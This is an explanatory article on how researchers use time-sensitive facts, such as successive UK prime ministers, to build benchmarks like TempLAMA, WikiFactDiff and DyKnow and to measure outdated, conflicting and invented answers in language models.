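# Time-sensitive facts as a test of outdated and conflicting knowledge in language models

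## Facts that change, and what they reveal about a language model

A time-sensitive fact is one whose correct answer changes over time while the question stays the same. For example, "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" had one correct answer in 2018 and another in 2021. Researchers ask such questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text. After training ends, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the facts continue to change. Using datasets of office holders, company heads and football coaches, researchers can examine what a model has stored, how old that information is, and how the model responds when it has stored both an older and a newer answer.

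Errors of this kind reach ordinary users. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), describes one answer that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and another that named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after Mark Rutte had replaced him. DW was one of 22 media organisations that took part in the test. Such an error can come from the assistant's weights or from an old web page it looked up, and the answer alone does not show which. The research described here is mostly about knowledge stored in the weights, which a model can produce without help from the prompt.

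### A fact as a function of time

Databases commonly store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Germany, capital, Berlin). Removing the object turns the triple into a query, "The capital of Germany is", which a language model can complete.

For a time-sensitive fact the object depends on the date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, put this in a form that most of the field could use. A fact φ is a subject together with a relation, and it comes with a list of tenures. Each tenure has a holder h, a start date and an end date. The correct answer at time t is then

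a*(φ, t) = hᵢ whenever startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ

Such a function is piecewise constant, meaning its value stays the same within each tenure and changes only at each transition, the dated change from one holder to the next. A tenure excludes its end date, so only the successor counts as the holder on the day of a handover. The function has no value while an office is vacant, and Elbadry and colleagues drop any query whose date falls in a vacancy.

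The British premiership since 2016 makes a convenient example, because it changed hands often and at uneven intervals.

| Holder | Tenure begins | Tenure ends | Coverage in text written up to September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theresa May | 13 July 2016 | 24 July 2019 | Whole tenure |
| Boris Johnson | 24 July 2019 | 6 September 2022 | Whole tenure |
| Liz Truss | 6 September 2022 | 25 October 2022 | First weeks at most |
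| Rishi Sunak | 25 October 2022 | 5 July 2024 | None of the tenure |
| Keir Starmer | 5 July 2024 | 20 July 2026 | None of the tenure |

Andy Burnham has held the office since. According to Geo News' *Andy Burnham becomes UK prime minister after meeting King Charles* (2026), Starmer resigned and the king appointed Burnham on the same day, so here the function's value changes from Starmer to Burnham without a gap.

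A question needs a date precise enough to leave only one correct answer. "Who was prime minister in 2022?" has three, but asking about 1 October 2022 leaves only Truss. Elbadry and colleagues ask about whole years, so they leave out cases where the holder changed partway through.

In the same notation, with τ for a model's cutoff, a fact has drifted for that model if a*(φ, τ), the correct answer at the cutoff, differs from a*(φ, now). The premiership has drifted for a model with a cutoff of late September 2022, since the answer then was Truss and is now Burnham. It has not drifted for a model trained last month, so drift depends on both the fact and the model. Because the formula compares only two dates, it misses changes that are later reversed. The British government's list *Past Prime Ministers* records that Harold Wilson was prime minister from 1964 to 1970 and again from 1974 to 1976.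 If an imaginary model with a cutoff in 1969 were questioned in 1975, the fact would count as undrifted, although the office had changed hands twice.

### What a model trained to September 2022 could know

The September 2022 cutoff belongs to a real model. Meta's model card in *Llama 2* (2023) gives that month as the end of the pretraining data, the great mass of text from which the model first learns. A developer's date of this sort is a stated cutoff. (The date that a model's knowledge of a source best matches, its effective cutoff, can be earlier.)

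Llama 2's pretraining text could include extensive coverage of May and Johnson. Truss took office on 6 September, so the text can cover at most about three and a half weeks of her premiership; the model card does not give the day collection stopped. Her tenure lasted 49 days, the shortest in British history according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UK Will Have Its Seventh Prime Minister in a Decade*. Sunak and Starmer could appear only as politicians who had not yet become prime minister. Both were prominent in 2022, and a model might name Starmer for 2025 by guessing that the leader of the opposition had won an election. A correct answer about a date after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

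According to the same model card, some of the tuning data, the smaller set of examples that turns a text predictor into an assistant, runs up to July 2023. The chat version of Llama 2 may therefore have been trained on text that names Sunak as prime minister. Elbadry and colleagues use a chat version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and set its cutoff at September 2022, so tuning could have taught the model a few facts that they treat as unknown to it. Most of their examples still look like outdated knowledge. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model answered Wolf, but Josh Shapiro held the office. Wolf is an outdated answer because he was governor earlier, whereas an invented answer would name someone who had never held the office.

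Newer models have the same limitation with newer events. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, lists cutoffs of January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, March 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and June 2025 for GPT-5.4. These dates come from developers' model cards or, where a developer gives no date, are inferred from the release date. If the dates are right, none of the three models can have learned in training that Burnham is prime minister, though they can still name him if they search the web.

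### Old and new statements in the same weights

A language model's training data mixes text from many dates, although Elbadry and colleagues define the cutoff as if the weights held something close to the world as it stood on the last day of training. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), web crawls from 2017 to 2020 made up 82% of the training data of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. Its developers also added, among other things, a copy of Wikipedia that *Dated Data* (2024) places in August 2022. The earlier crawls would describe May as prime minister and the later ones Johnson, while the Wikipedia copy dates from Johnson's last full month in office. Crawls also pick up pages that are years old, so David Cameron, who left office in 2016, would appear as prime minister too.

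RedPajamas, another training collection in the same *Dated Data* table, combines crawls from 2019 to 2023 with a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Four prime ministers held office during that period, and the collection will include pages that describe each of them as the current one.

The model also doesn't read these pages in order, because developers shuffle the text before training. Fierro and colleagues point out that a fact whose answer changes over time may therefore look to the model much like a fact with several answers at once, such as which countries border Germany. The sentence "The prime minister, Theresa May, said on Tuesday", for example, doesn't include the year. The model can learn the order of officeholders only from dates elsewhere on the page, words like "former", and other context.

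Office holders are well suited to studying how language models handle changing facts. An office usually has one holder at a time, which makes answers easy to mark. By contrast, Fierro and colleagues give the example of the footballer Gianluigi Buffon, who played for both Paris Saint-Germain and Italy in 2018, so "Which team does Buffon play for?" had two right answers at the same time. The dates of office are also public, often to the day. Elbadry and colleagues chose four relations (head of government, head coach, chair and owner) because the holders change often, the public database Wikidata dates the changes precisely, and together the relations cover politics, sport and business. Most usefully, the subject and relation stay the same when the holder changes, so a researcher can compare a model's answers for 2018 and 2021 using prompts that differ only in the year.

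*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) requires each holder to have a minimum tenure, so that the older answer had time to become common in the training text. Truss, whose tenure was short, makes a poor test case, since a model that fails to name her may have seen too little about her.

### Three questions for the datasets

Researchers have built datasets of dated facts, of which TempLAMA is an early one, to answer three different questions.

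One way to estimate when a model's knowledge stops is to ask who was British prime minister in each successive year and see when the correct answers end. A single office gives only a rough estimate. If Boris Johnson is the latest prime minister a model can name, its knowledge might end at any point between July 2019 and September 2022. Asking about hundreds of offices that changed hands on different dates narrows the range.

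When asked who the UK prime minister is, a model may answer "May" on one occasion and "Johnson" on another without connecting either name to a period. To test whether it makes that connection, researchers vary the year in the question and check whether the answer changes to match. They also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, for signs that it treats a mutable fact (the kind that can change) differently from a fixed one such as a birthplace.

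Facts that change also test which answer a model gives when an older and a newer one conflict. Both answers may be stored in the weights. Hossain and colleagues study parametric temporal conflict, in which a model gives the older answer by default but the newer one when the prompt includes a date cue such as "As of 2024". The newer answer may also come from the prompt itself. If a user's prompt states that Andy Burnham is prime minister but the model would otherwise answer Johnson, the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge, which is called a context conflict.

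### A missing answer and an answer withheld

Suppose we ask a model with a September 2022 cutoff "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" and it answers "Boris Johnson". It may never have learned that Liz Truss replaced him, or it may have learned this but still answer "Johnson" because it associates his name more strongly with the plain form of the question. A benchmark that counts right and wrong answers records the same error in both cases.

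Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, made the general version of this distinction measurable. An empty shelf is a fact that the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact that it fails to recall. They ask each question eight times and compute the share of correct answers, leaving out any that an automatic grader could not mark as right or wrong. They count a fact as encoded if that share exceeds one half on at least one of two tests that imitate training. In the first, the model is given a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer, and in the second the same passage ends in a question. They count the fact as known only if the share exceeds one half on each of four ordinary questions, which are phrased differently and ask about the fact in both directions. The standard for encoding is deliberately looser because one success is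 enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas reliable knowledge should survive a change of wording.

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on 2,150 facts. The models encoded 95 to 98% of them but, without step-by-step reasoning, failed to recall 25 to 33%. Much of what looks like ignorance in large models is therefore a failure to recall facts they have stored. The study deliberately excluded facts that change, so its percentages do not apply to facts such as who is prime minister. Its test would also need rethinking for such facts, because completing a 2018 news story with "Theresa May" shows that a model stored her name, but not whom it takes to be in office now.

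An advantage of time-sensitive facts is that researchers know the likely competing answer in advance. If a model answers "Boris Johnson" when asked who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is, a researcher can add a date and ask, "As of 15 September 2022, who was the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" If the model now answers "Liz Truss", her name was already in its weights, but the undated question failed to elicit it. If it still answers "Boris Johnson", the result is less conclusive, because the newer answer may be absent from the weights or this prompt may not elicit it.

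The two diagnoses also call for different repairs. A missing fact has to be supplied in a document in the prompt or added to the weights through further training or editing. Hossain and colleagues found that including a date in the question is often enough to elicit a fact that the model has stored but does not output.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Some of the evidence requires only prompts and answers, so Calderon and colleagues could test commercial models. The rest requires access to the weights, so most studies of internals use open-weight models, which anyone may download. The models they use have about 1 to 12 billion parameters; Hossain and colleagues, for instance, use four with 1.5 to 8 billion. These are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and results from them may not apply to those systems.

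The simplest measurement is the log-probability of an answer. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a prompt asks for the prime minister and each name is two tokens long. If the model gives "Boris" a probability of 0.4 and then "Johnson" 0.9, the natural logarithms are −0.92 and −0.11, with a mean of −0.51. If it gives "Liz" 0.1 and then "Truss" 0.8, the mean is −1.26, so Johnson scores higher. Hossain and colleagues score all their answers by the mean instead of the sum, which keeps long names from scoring lower merely because they have more tokens. They count a newer answer as recoverable if its mean under a date cue is at least −3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. This threshold is low enough that a name can meet it without being the one the model would write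 on its own.

The other tools examine how the model gets from prompt to prediction. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token of the prompt through a stack of layers. The models in Hossain and colleagues have 28 or 32 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, to which every layer adds its output. This vector is called the residual stream. In "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", the vector at "is" initially encodes little more than that word. The model computes the next token from the vector at the last layer, so by then it must contain whatever the model needs to rank "Boris" against "Liz".

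Each layer adds contributions from its attention heads and from an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). An attention head copies information between positions. In "In 2018, the prime minister of the United Kingdom was", for example, a head may carry information about "2018" forward to "was", where the model makes its prediction. A layer has many heads, which work in parallel. The MLP processes each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a kind of lookup. Given a vector that already combines "United Kingdom" with "prime minister", it might add something that makes "Johnson" more likely.

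Researchers find out what information a vector contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. One could collect the residual-stream vectors for thousands of questions, label each question by whether its answer can change, and fit a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The probe might learn an easier cue instead, such as the word "president". Fierro and colleagues guard against this by testing their probes on kinds of fact absent from the training data and by measuring how well a classifier does when given only the words of the question. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

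The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three drifted facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts score 0.5 and 0.2, the drifted fact scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common positive cases are, so when they are rare, a probe with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

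To find out whether a piece of information affects the model's answer, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In an ablation, they switch off a component, for example by setting the output of one attention head to zero. If the model's answer for 2018 then changes from "Theresa May" to "Boris Johnson", the head was necessary for the correct answer. If the answer stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have compensated for its loss.

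Activation patching replaces a model's activations rather than removing them, as ablation does. Hossain and colleagues run a model on a question with a date cue and again on the same question without it. They copy the residual-stream vector at the last token of the dated prompt into the corresponding position in the undated run, one layer at a time, and check whether the preferred answer changes from the older holder to the newer one. If it does, the vector copied at that layer carries enough information to change the answer. Results from the very last layers need some care because the vector there already more or less contains the answer.

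Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations. Hossain and colleagues subtract the undated vector from the dated one for many questions and average the differences into a single direction Δ. They then add a multiple of Δ to the residual stream of an undated question, h′ = h + αΔ, where α sets the strength, to test whether the model switches from "Johnson" to "Truss" as if the question had included a date. Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change an answer, so they repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors changed the preferred answer in 18 to 31% of cases, depending on the model, and only the effect of steering beyond that baseline counts.

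## How the datasets are built from dated records

Most datasets of time-sensitive facts start from Wikidata, where volunteers record statements such as "the head of government of the United Kingdom is Boris Johnson" with start and end dates. A program can turn thousands of these dated statements into questions with known answers. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues built TempLAMA this way in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), and later datasets use much of the same method.

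"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" builds its dataset, TempLAMA, from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata. It draws on the 482,000 facts that have a start or end date after 2010 and whose subject and object both have Wikipedia pages. The dataset covers the nine relations with the most subjects whose object changed over time. Each relation has one sentence template, which is filled in with the 1,000 most frequent subjects and leaves a gap for the object, as in "X is the head of the government of United Kingdom". Each fact becomes a separate query for every year from 2010 to 2020 in which it held, which gives 50,310 queries.

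About two thirds of the queries are about a person's employer, sports team, political party, position or place of education. The rest are about who coaches, chairs, governs or owns an organisation or place. Queries about people often have more than one right answer, such as Buffon's club and national team, and so do queries about an office in a year when its holder changes. Dhingra and colleagues accept every listed answer and score the model against the closest one. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), which still uses TempLAMA, keeps only the years with a single correct answer.

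A more serious weakness is that a model can do well on TempLAMA while ignoring the year. A model that always answered "David Cameron" would be right for seven of the eleven British queries, because he was prime minister in those seven years. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the correct answer is the subject's most frequent one in 70.69% of TempLAMA questions. That paper's own dataset includes a subject and relation only if they have at least three dated answers, so a fixed answer is correct less often.

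### Training with a year prefix

Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA to test the effect of adding dates to training texts. They suspected that a model trained on undated articles, some placing LeBron James on the Cavaliers and others on the Lakers, ends up with low confidence in both answers. They therefore started each training text with its year of publication, as in "year: 2014", and each question with a year.

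They tested it on a 737-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. They trained one copy on news articles from 2010 to 2018 without dates and another on the same articles with the year prefix. They also trained nine models, one for each year. They scored the answers with token-level F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Theresa May" and the model writes "Theresa Villiers", half the words in each answer appear in the other, so the F1 is 50.

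| Model | TempLAMA 2010–18 | TempLAMA 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra news training | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| News without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| News with year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix added only 1.5 points for 2010–18, far less than training on news did. Even this comparison somewhat favours the prefix, because the model trained without dates was not given the year with the question. For the 2011 question about who headed the British government, that model answered "Theresa May", while the model with the prefix answered "David Cameron". The gain also depended on model size. Over all eleven years, the prefix made almost no difference to a model with 110 million parameters (20.7 without it, 20.5 with it) but raised the score of a model with 11 billion from 28.4 to 30.5.

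None of the models could name people who took office after the training period. The model with the prefix scored better for 2019–20 because it was more likely to carry forward answers that had not changed. The prefix was more useful for updating. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training on a mixture of 2019 news and older articles, the model without dates learned the new facts but lost some of the old ones. With an even mixture, the model with the prefix needed 10,000 further steps to match one trained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

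### From dated statements to transitions

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,746 transitions to study cases where an older and a newer answer compete. Each transition consists of two successive holders of a position and the date on which one replaced the other. They first used SPARQL, the language for searching Wikidata, to request every recorded holder of five kinds of position: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each result includes the holder's name, the start and end dates and a rank, which lets them leave out statements that Wikidata's editors have marked as deprecated.

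Next, they sorted the holders of each position by start date and paired each with the one that followed. A position with k holders in a row yields up to k − 1 candidate transitions, each dated to the day the newer holder started. A candidate then had to pass four checks:

- The two tenures must abut. The older holder's end date and the newer holder's start date may differ by at most 60 days in either direction, which allows for imprecise dates but excludes long vacancies and long overlaps.
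- The older holder must have served at least 180 days.
- The position must have one holder at a time, and the two holders must be different people. Wikidata lists Stephen Harper's three terms as Canadian prime minister separately, for instance, so simple pairing would produce two "transitions" from Harper to Harper.
- Both holders must have an English name in Wikidata, because some entries have only an identification number.

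Hossain and colleagues also removed duplicates and any transition dated before 2010 or after 2024. They then used a template to turn each remaining record into two questions, one without a date ("Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom?") and one with a date from the newer holder's tenure ("As of 2020, who was the head of government of the United Kingdom?").

The table applies these rules to British prime ministers' official dates in office. Wikidata's dates could differ by a day or two, which would not affect the outcomes.

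| Transition | Date | Older holder's days in office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to Johnson | 24 July 2019 | 1,106 | Admitted |
| Johnson to Truss | 6 September 2022 | 1,140 | Admitted |
| Truss to Sunak | 25 October 2022 | 49 | Rejected, tenure too short |
| Sunak to Starmer | 5 July 2024 | 619 | Admitted |
| Starmer to Burnham | 20 July 2026 | 745 | Rejected, after 2024 |

The minimum tenure applies only to the earlier officeholder in each record, so Liz Truss, who was prime minister for 49 days, can appear as Boris Johnson's successor but not as Rishi Sunak's predecessor.

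Liz Truss's surviving record would make a poor question because the template takes a year, and 2022 had three prime ministers. The undated question is also awkward, since "newer" in this benchmark means only the later of two holders, and neither Johnson nor Truss is prime minister now. A model that would answer "Keir Starmer" or "Rishi Sunak" is still scored on whether it assigns a higher probability to "Boris Johnson" or "Liz Truss". The benchmark can therefore show which of two names is more probable for a model, but not always whether the model is up to date. Excluding records whose newer answer is not recoverable for a given model reduces the problem somewhat.

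The 60-day allowance can also hide a missing entry. If Wikidata had no entry for Truss, the program would pair Johnson with Sunak, and the 49-day gap between them would pass as a direct handover. When Wikidata splits a tenure into terms, the 180 days run from the start of the most recent statement, so a leader who resigned soon after re-election could fail the check despite years in office.

Hossain and colleagues use "verified" to mean only that a record passes these automatic rules. They reran the rules on all 8,746 records and found no violations, but this check cannot detect a wrong date or name in Wikidata itself. They have released a sample of 200 records, with at least 20 from each relation, for people to check by hand. That checking is unfinished, and the error rate is still unknown.

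The number of transitions also varies widely by relation. Heads of government account for 3,583, head coaches for 2,391 and chairpersons for 2,381, but chief executives account for only 208 and heads of state for 183. These last two groups make up 4.5% of the records, so an average over the whole benchmark barely reflects them. Hossain and colleagues report results for each relation separately.

There are only about 200 countries, so most of the many head-of-government transitions must concern cities and regions, where "head of government" usually means a mayor. A model's training data probably contains much less about a small town's mayor than about a prime minister. Place names can also be ambiguous. Many American towns are called Springfield, so a question that names only "Springfield" does not identify one of them. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an English label does not fully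 distinguish things that share a name.

### Complete timelines

A transition record contains only two names, so if a model answers "David Cameron" to a question built from the Johnson–Truss record, the record does not show whether Cameron ever held the office. Elbadry and colleagues therefore retrieved the full sequence of holders for each fact from a copy of Wikidata that they froze on 27 April 2026. This lets them tell an outdated answer from an invented one and determine for each model whether a fact has drifted.

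Their dataset has 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts, an average of between two and three years per fact. The years run from 2010 to 2026, with more queries about recent ones. Its four relations (head of government, head coach, chair and owner) are the ones among TempLAMA's nine that start from an organisation or a place. Such questions are more likely to have only one answer at a time.

The rule against years with a change of holder removes many queries about positions that change hands often. For the British premiership, it excludes 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2024. The correct answer is May for 2017 and 2018, Johnson for 2020 and 2021, Sunak for 2023 and Starmer for 2025. Truss is never the correct answer, but her name stays in the timeline, so a model that gave it for 2025 would still count as naming a former holder. Only people who held a position for at least one full calendar year can be correct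 answers. Football coaches are often dismissed in mid-season, so those who remain as correct answers are probably longer-serving and better known than coaches in general.

### Comparing two copies of Wikidata

Researchers can compare an old copy of the database with a newer one instead of reading the dates of each tenure. For *WikiFactDiff*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) compared Wikidata on 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. They wanted realistic material for testing knowledge editing, in which researchers alter a model's weights to replace individual facts. Earlier tests had used invented changes, such as turning Albert Einstein from a physicist into a biologist. The team chose the first date so that the new facts would be more recent than the Pile, a public collection of text on which developers had trained several open models.

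Simply comparing the two copies of Wikidata would find many false changes, because volunteers often add old facts. A village's population, for example, might appear in the second copy only because nobody had entered it before. Ammar Khodja and colleagues instead use start and end dates to sort facts into new, obsolete and static ones. When their rules cannot classify a fact, they discard every fact with the same subject and relation.

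WikiFactDiff contains 327,688 updates covering 675 relations, but only 32,875, about a tenth, replace one answer with another. Another 155,105 add a kind of information that the earlier copy lacked for an existing subject, such as a date of death, and 132,857 describe things that did not exist at the earlier date, such as ChatGPT. Most of the updates therefore add new knowledge and have no older answer to conflict with.

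Like the formula for drift, a comparison of two dates misses whatever happened between them. Johnson was prime minister in January 2021 and Sunak in February 2023. Ammar Khodja and colleagues describe leaving out facts that started and stopped being true between the two copies, so Truss would normally disappear and Sunak would seem to have succeeded Johnson directly. This does little harm in a test of editing, which aims to install the latest answer, but the data could not be used to ask who was in office in the autumn of 2022.

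For their experiments, they cut the replacements to 10,412, mainly by thinning out changes in population figures, and edited GPT-J, a model trained on the Pile. Before any editing, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 44.6% of cases, even though the changes came after its training data. Many answers in this subset are numbers and other values, so near-ties between two unfamiliar figures may explain much of this.

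The best editing method overall, ROME, raised the figure to 99.7%. After a ROME edit, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 95.5 percentage points on the sentence used for the edit, but by only 59.5 points on rewordings of that sentence. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead gave margins of 58.6 and 30.8 points, respectively.

### Questions written from database queries

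TempLAMA has nine sentence templates and the transition benchmark has two question patterns, so their questions vary little in how they refer to time. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) present TDBench, a system that generates more varied questions from any table whose rows have start and end dates.

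The first step is to find columns that determine a unique answer at each moment. Database designers express this as a temporal functional dependency, for example

country, role →ᵀ name

A temporal functional dependency from country and role to name means that if two rows have the same country and role, and their periods overlap, they must also have the same name. This formalises the single-holder check. An ordinary functional dependency would require a country to have the same president for ever, whereas the temporal version lets the name change between periods. The database owner normally declares the dependency, and the method works only if the data satisfy it. Hossain and colleagues found that Wikidata listed two current chief executives for the GNOME Foundation, which develops free software. A dependency from organisation and role to name would fail here.

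TDBench then writes a database query that combines the chosen columns with a condition on the dates. The conditions cover the 13 ways two periods can relate, such as one ending before the other begins, one ending exactly when the other begins, or one lying inside the other. GPT-4o translates the query into English, and the database supplies the answer. For example, one question is which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, and the query also returns his last day in office, 1 January 2019, so that an evaluator can check the date a model gives in its explanation.

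This method makes Truss usable as a test case. Requiring one period to fall within another could produce the question "Which British prime minister both took and left office between August and December 2022?", to which she is the only answer. The method can also generate questions with several correct answers or none, which a dataset of successive holders cannot do. Kim and colleagues join two tables to make questions that require an intermediate step, such as who led the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics.

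They generated 6,177 questions from Wikipedia data on countries, athletes, organisations and the Olympics, and 1,704 from other tables on subjects such as carbon taxes and same-sex marriage laws. GPT-4o translated the database queries into English, which makes the questions more varied and less stiff than fixed templates would, but introduces translation errors that templates avoid. In their check, it translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, so roughly one question in twelve may not match its query. The stored answer would then be right for the query but possibly wrong for the English question.

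### Missing dates

All of these methods depend on dates that volunteers may not have entered, and each handles missing dates differently. Dhingra and colleagues treat a fact with no start date as true from the beginning of the period they cover. If Wikidata records that a coach left a club in 2018 but not when he arrived, TempLAMA accepts his name for every year from 2010 to 2018, even if he arrived in 2017. A model that names him for 2012 is therefore marked correct, as is one that names his predecessor, if the predecessor is also listed. Ammar Khodja and colleagues likewise treat a missing start or end date as unlimited, although their later rules remove many doubtful cases.

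Hossain and colleagues reject a transition when one of the required dates is missing. They give the example of a chief executive named Fadell, whose record had an end date in June 2016 but no start date. Rejecting these transitions keeps false answers out of the dataset but makes it less representative, because editors are more likely to enter full dates for well-known positions. Those positions also usually appear more often in models' training data, so results on the remaining records may overstate how well a model handles changes in general.

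### Answer keys that age

An answer key can also go out of date after publication. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so it marks a model wrong for answering "India". *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this problem is in five widely used factual benchmarks.

A language model first picked out the questions whose answers can change. Wikipedia was then searched for the current answer to each, along with the wider web if Wikipedia did not suffice, and GPT-4o-mini extracted an answer from the results. The benchmark's key, the answer from the search and the responses of eight language models were then compared.

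Their dataset drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions for which the benchmark's answer key differs from the answer found by searching. The evaluation misleading rate is the share of these questions for which a model's answer matches the search but not the key, so an up-to-date answer is marked wrong. If 100 questions are time-sensitive, 30 have outdated keys and a model gives the current answer to 12 of those 30, the drift score is 30% and the misleading rate is 12%. The results below are as of 19 July 2025.

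| Benchmark | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.05% | 9.16–19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.78% | 7.56–17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.19% | 9.52–24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.88% | 8.13–23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.26% | 10.51–22.46% |

These percentages refer only to the time-sensitive questions, so the outdated share of each whole benchmark is smaller. Jiang and colleagues also compared how often each model agreed with the search and with the key. In 70% of the combinations of model and benchmark, the model agreed with the search more often.

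In a manual check of 105 samples, the retrieved answer reflected the search evidence in 89.52% of cases, so some of the apparent drift is probably retrieval error. BoolQ's score looks especially doubtful because its questions have yes-or-no answers, and a search that answered at random would disagree with the key about half the time. Age alone does not explain the differences between datasets, since TruthfulQA, released in 2022, has almost the same score as TriviaQA, from 2017.

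GPT-4o-mini had a misleading rate of 24.06% on Natural Questions, where the drift score is 24.19%. Taken literally, this means that it gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated answer key. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are more often up to date. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the reference answers from the search results, and Qwen2.5-14B, the other model they single out for high rates, decided when the search should continue. Some of the agreement may therefore come from using the same models to produce the reference answers and to answer the questions.

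Putting a date in the question prevents most of this ageing. Theresa May remains the correct answer for 2018 no matter who takes office later, and only a correction to the historical record could change that. Questions about the current year can still go out of date. When Elbadry and colleagues froze their copy of Wikidata in April 2026, Starmer had been the only prime minister that year. Burnham replaced him in July, so a question about 2026 now has two correct answers, and their own rule would exclude it.

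Questions about the present need an answer key that is kept up to date. Kim and colleagues point out that RealTimeQA, a dataset of questions collected weekly from the news, is no longer updated because of the cost. Their own system can regenerate its questions whenever the underlying table changes. But two models tested in different months would then be scored against different keys, so to compare the models, researchers need to save a dated copy of the questions and answers.

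## How an answer is judged current, outdated or invented

Even with an up-to-date answer key, a score that counts only right and wrong answers doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose we ask two models in October 2026 who the British prime minister is. One answers "Keir Starmer", who left office in July, and the other answers "David Miliband", who has never held it. The first model has probably stored a fact that later changed, and newer training data would correct it. The second may name a plausible politician whenever it lacks the answer.

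### Three labels

In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) ask models questions in the present tense, such as "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's club?", and retrieve every club Wikidata lists for him. They label an answer correct if it matches the current entry, outdated if it matches an earlier one and irrelevant if it matches none. When they wrote, Al-Nassr was correct, Juventus was outdated and the Lakers, a basketball team, were irrelevant. "Irrelevant" is broader than "invented" because it also covers evasive replies and real former clubs missing from Wikidata.

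The study put 130 time-sensitive questions to 24 models. The questions concern large economies, famous athletes and major organisations, which most training datasets cover well. The answer key dates from 18 December 2023, so the results are out of date, but they show what the labels "current", "outdated" and "invented" add.

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26% | 42% | 32% |
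| Bloom | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| OLMo 7B | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| Llama-3 8B | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 13% | 7% |

Bloom and OLMo 7B have the same accuracy. But three quarters of Bloom's errors were outdated answers, compared with just over half of OLMo's.

Mousavi and colleagues score generously, asking each question in three wordings and keeping the best result. A model asked to name the UK prime minister in December 2023 would count as correct if it answered "Rishi Sunak" once and "Boris Johnson" twice. If none of the three is correct, an outdated answer takes precedence over an irrelevant one. Most of the models often changed their answers between wordings, so a user who asked only once would have got a correct answer less often than the table indicates.

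### Five states

These labels compare an answer only with the present. If a model's training data ended in September 2022, it would get the same label for naming Theresa May as prime minister as for naming Liz Truss, even though Truss held the office when the data ended and May had left it three years earlier.

Elbadry and colleagues also take the model's cutoff into account. They match each answer against the full timeline of holders and assign it to one of five states. All their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff is September 2022. As before, "drifted" means that the correct answer has changed since the cutoff.

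| State | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Drifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | No |
| Anachronism | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | No |
| Stale recall | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Yes |
| Obsolete-current | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Yes |
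| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Yes |

Toshiba, Tuchel and Wolf are outdated answers in the sense used so far, and Bilić is an invented one. Sharp took control of the laptop maker Dynabook in 2018, so the model's training data could have included the change. The model still gave Toshiba, an earlier owner, for a year when Sharp was already in control.

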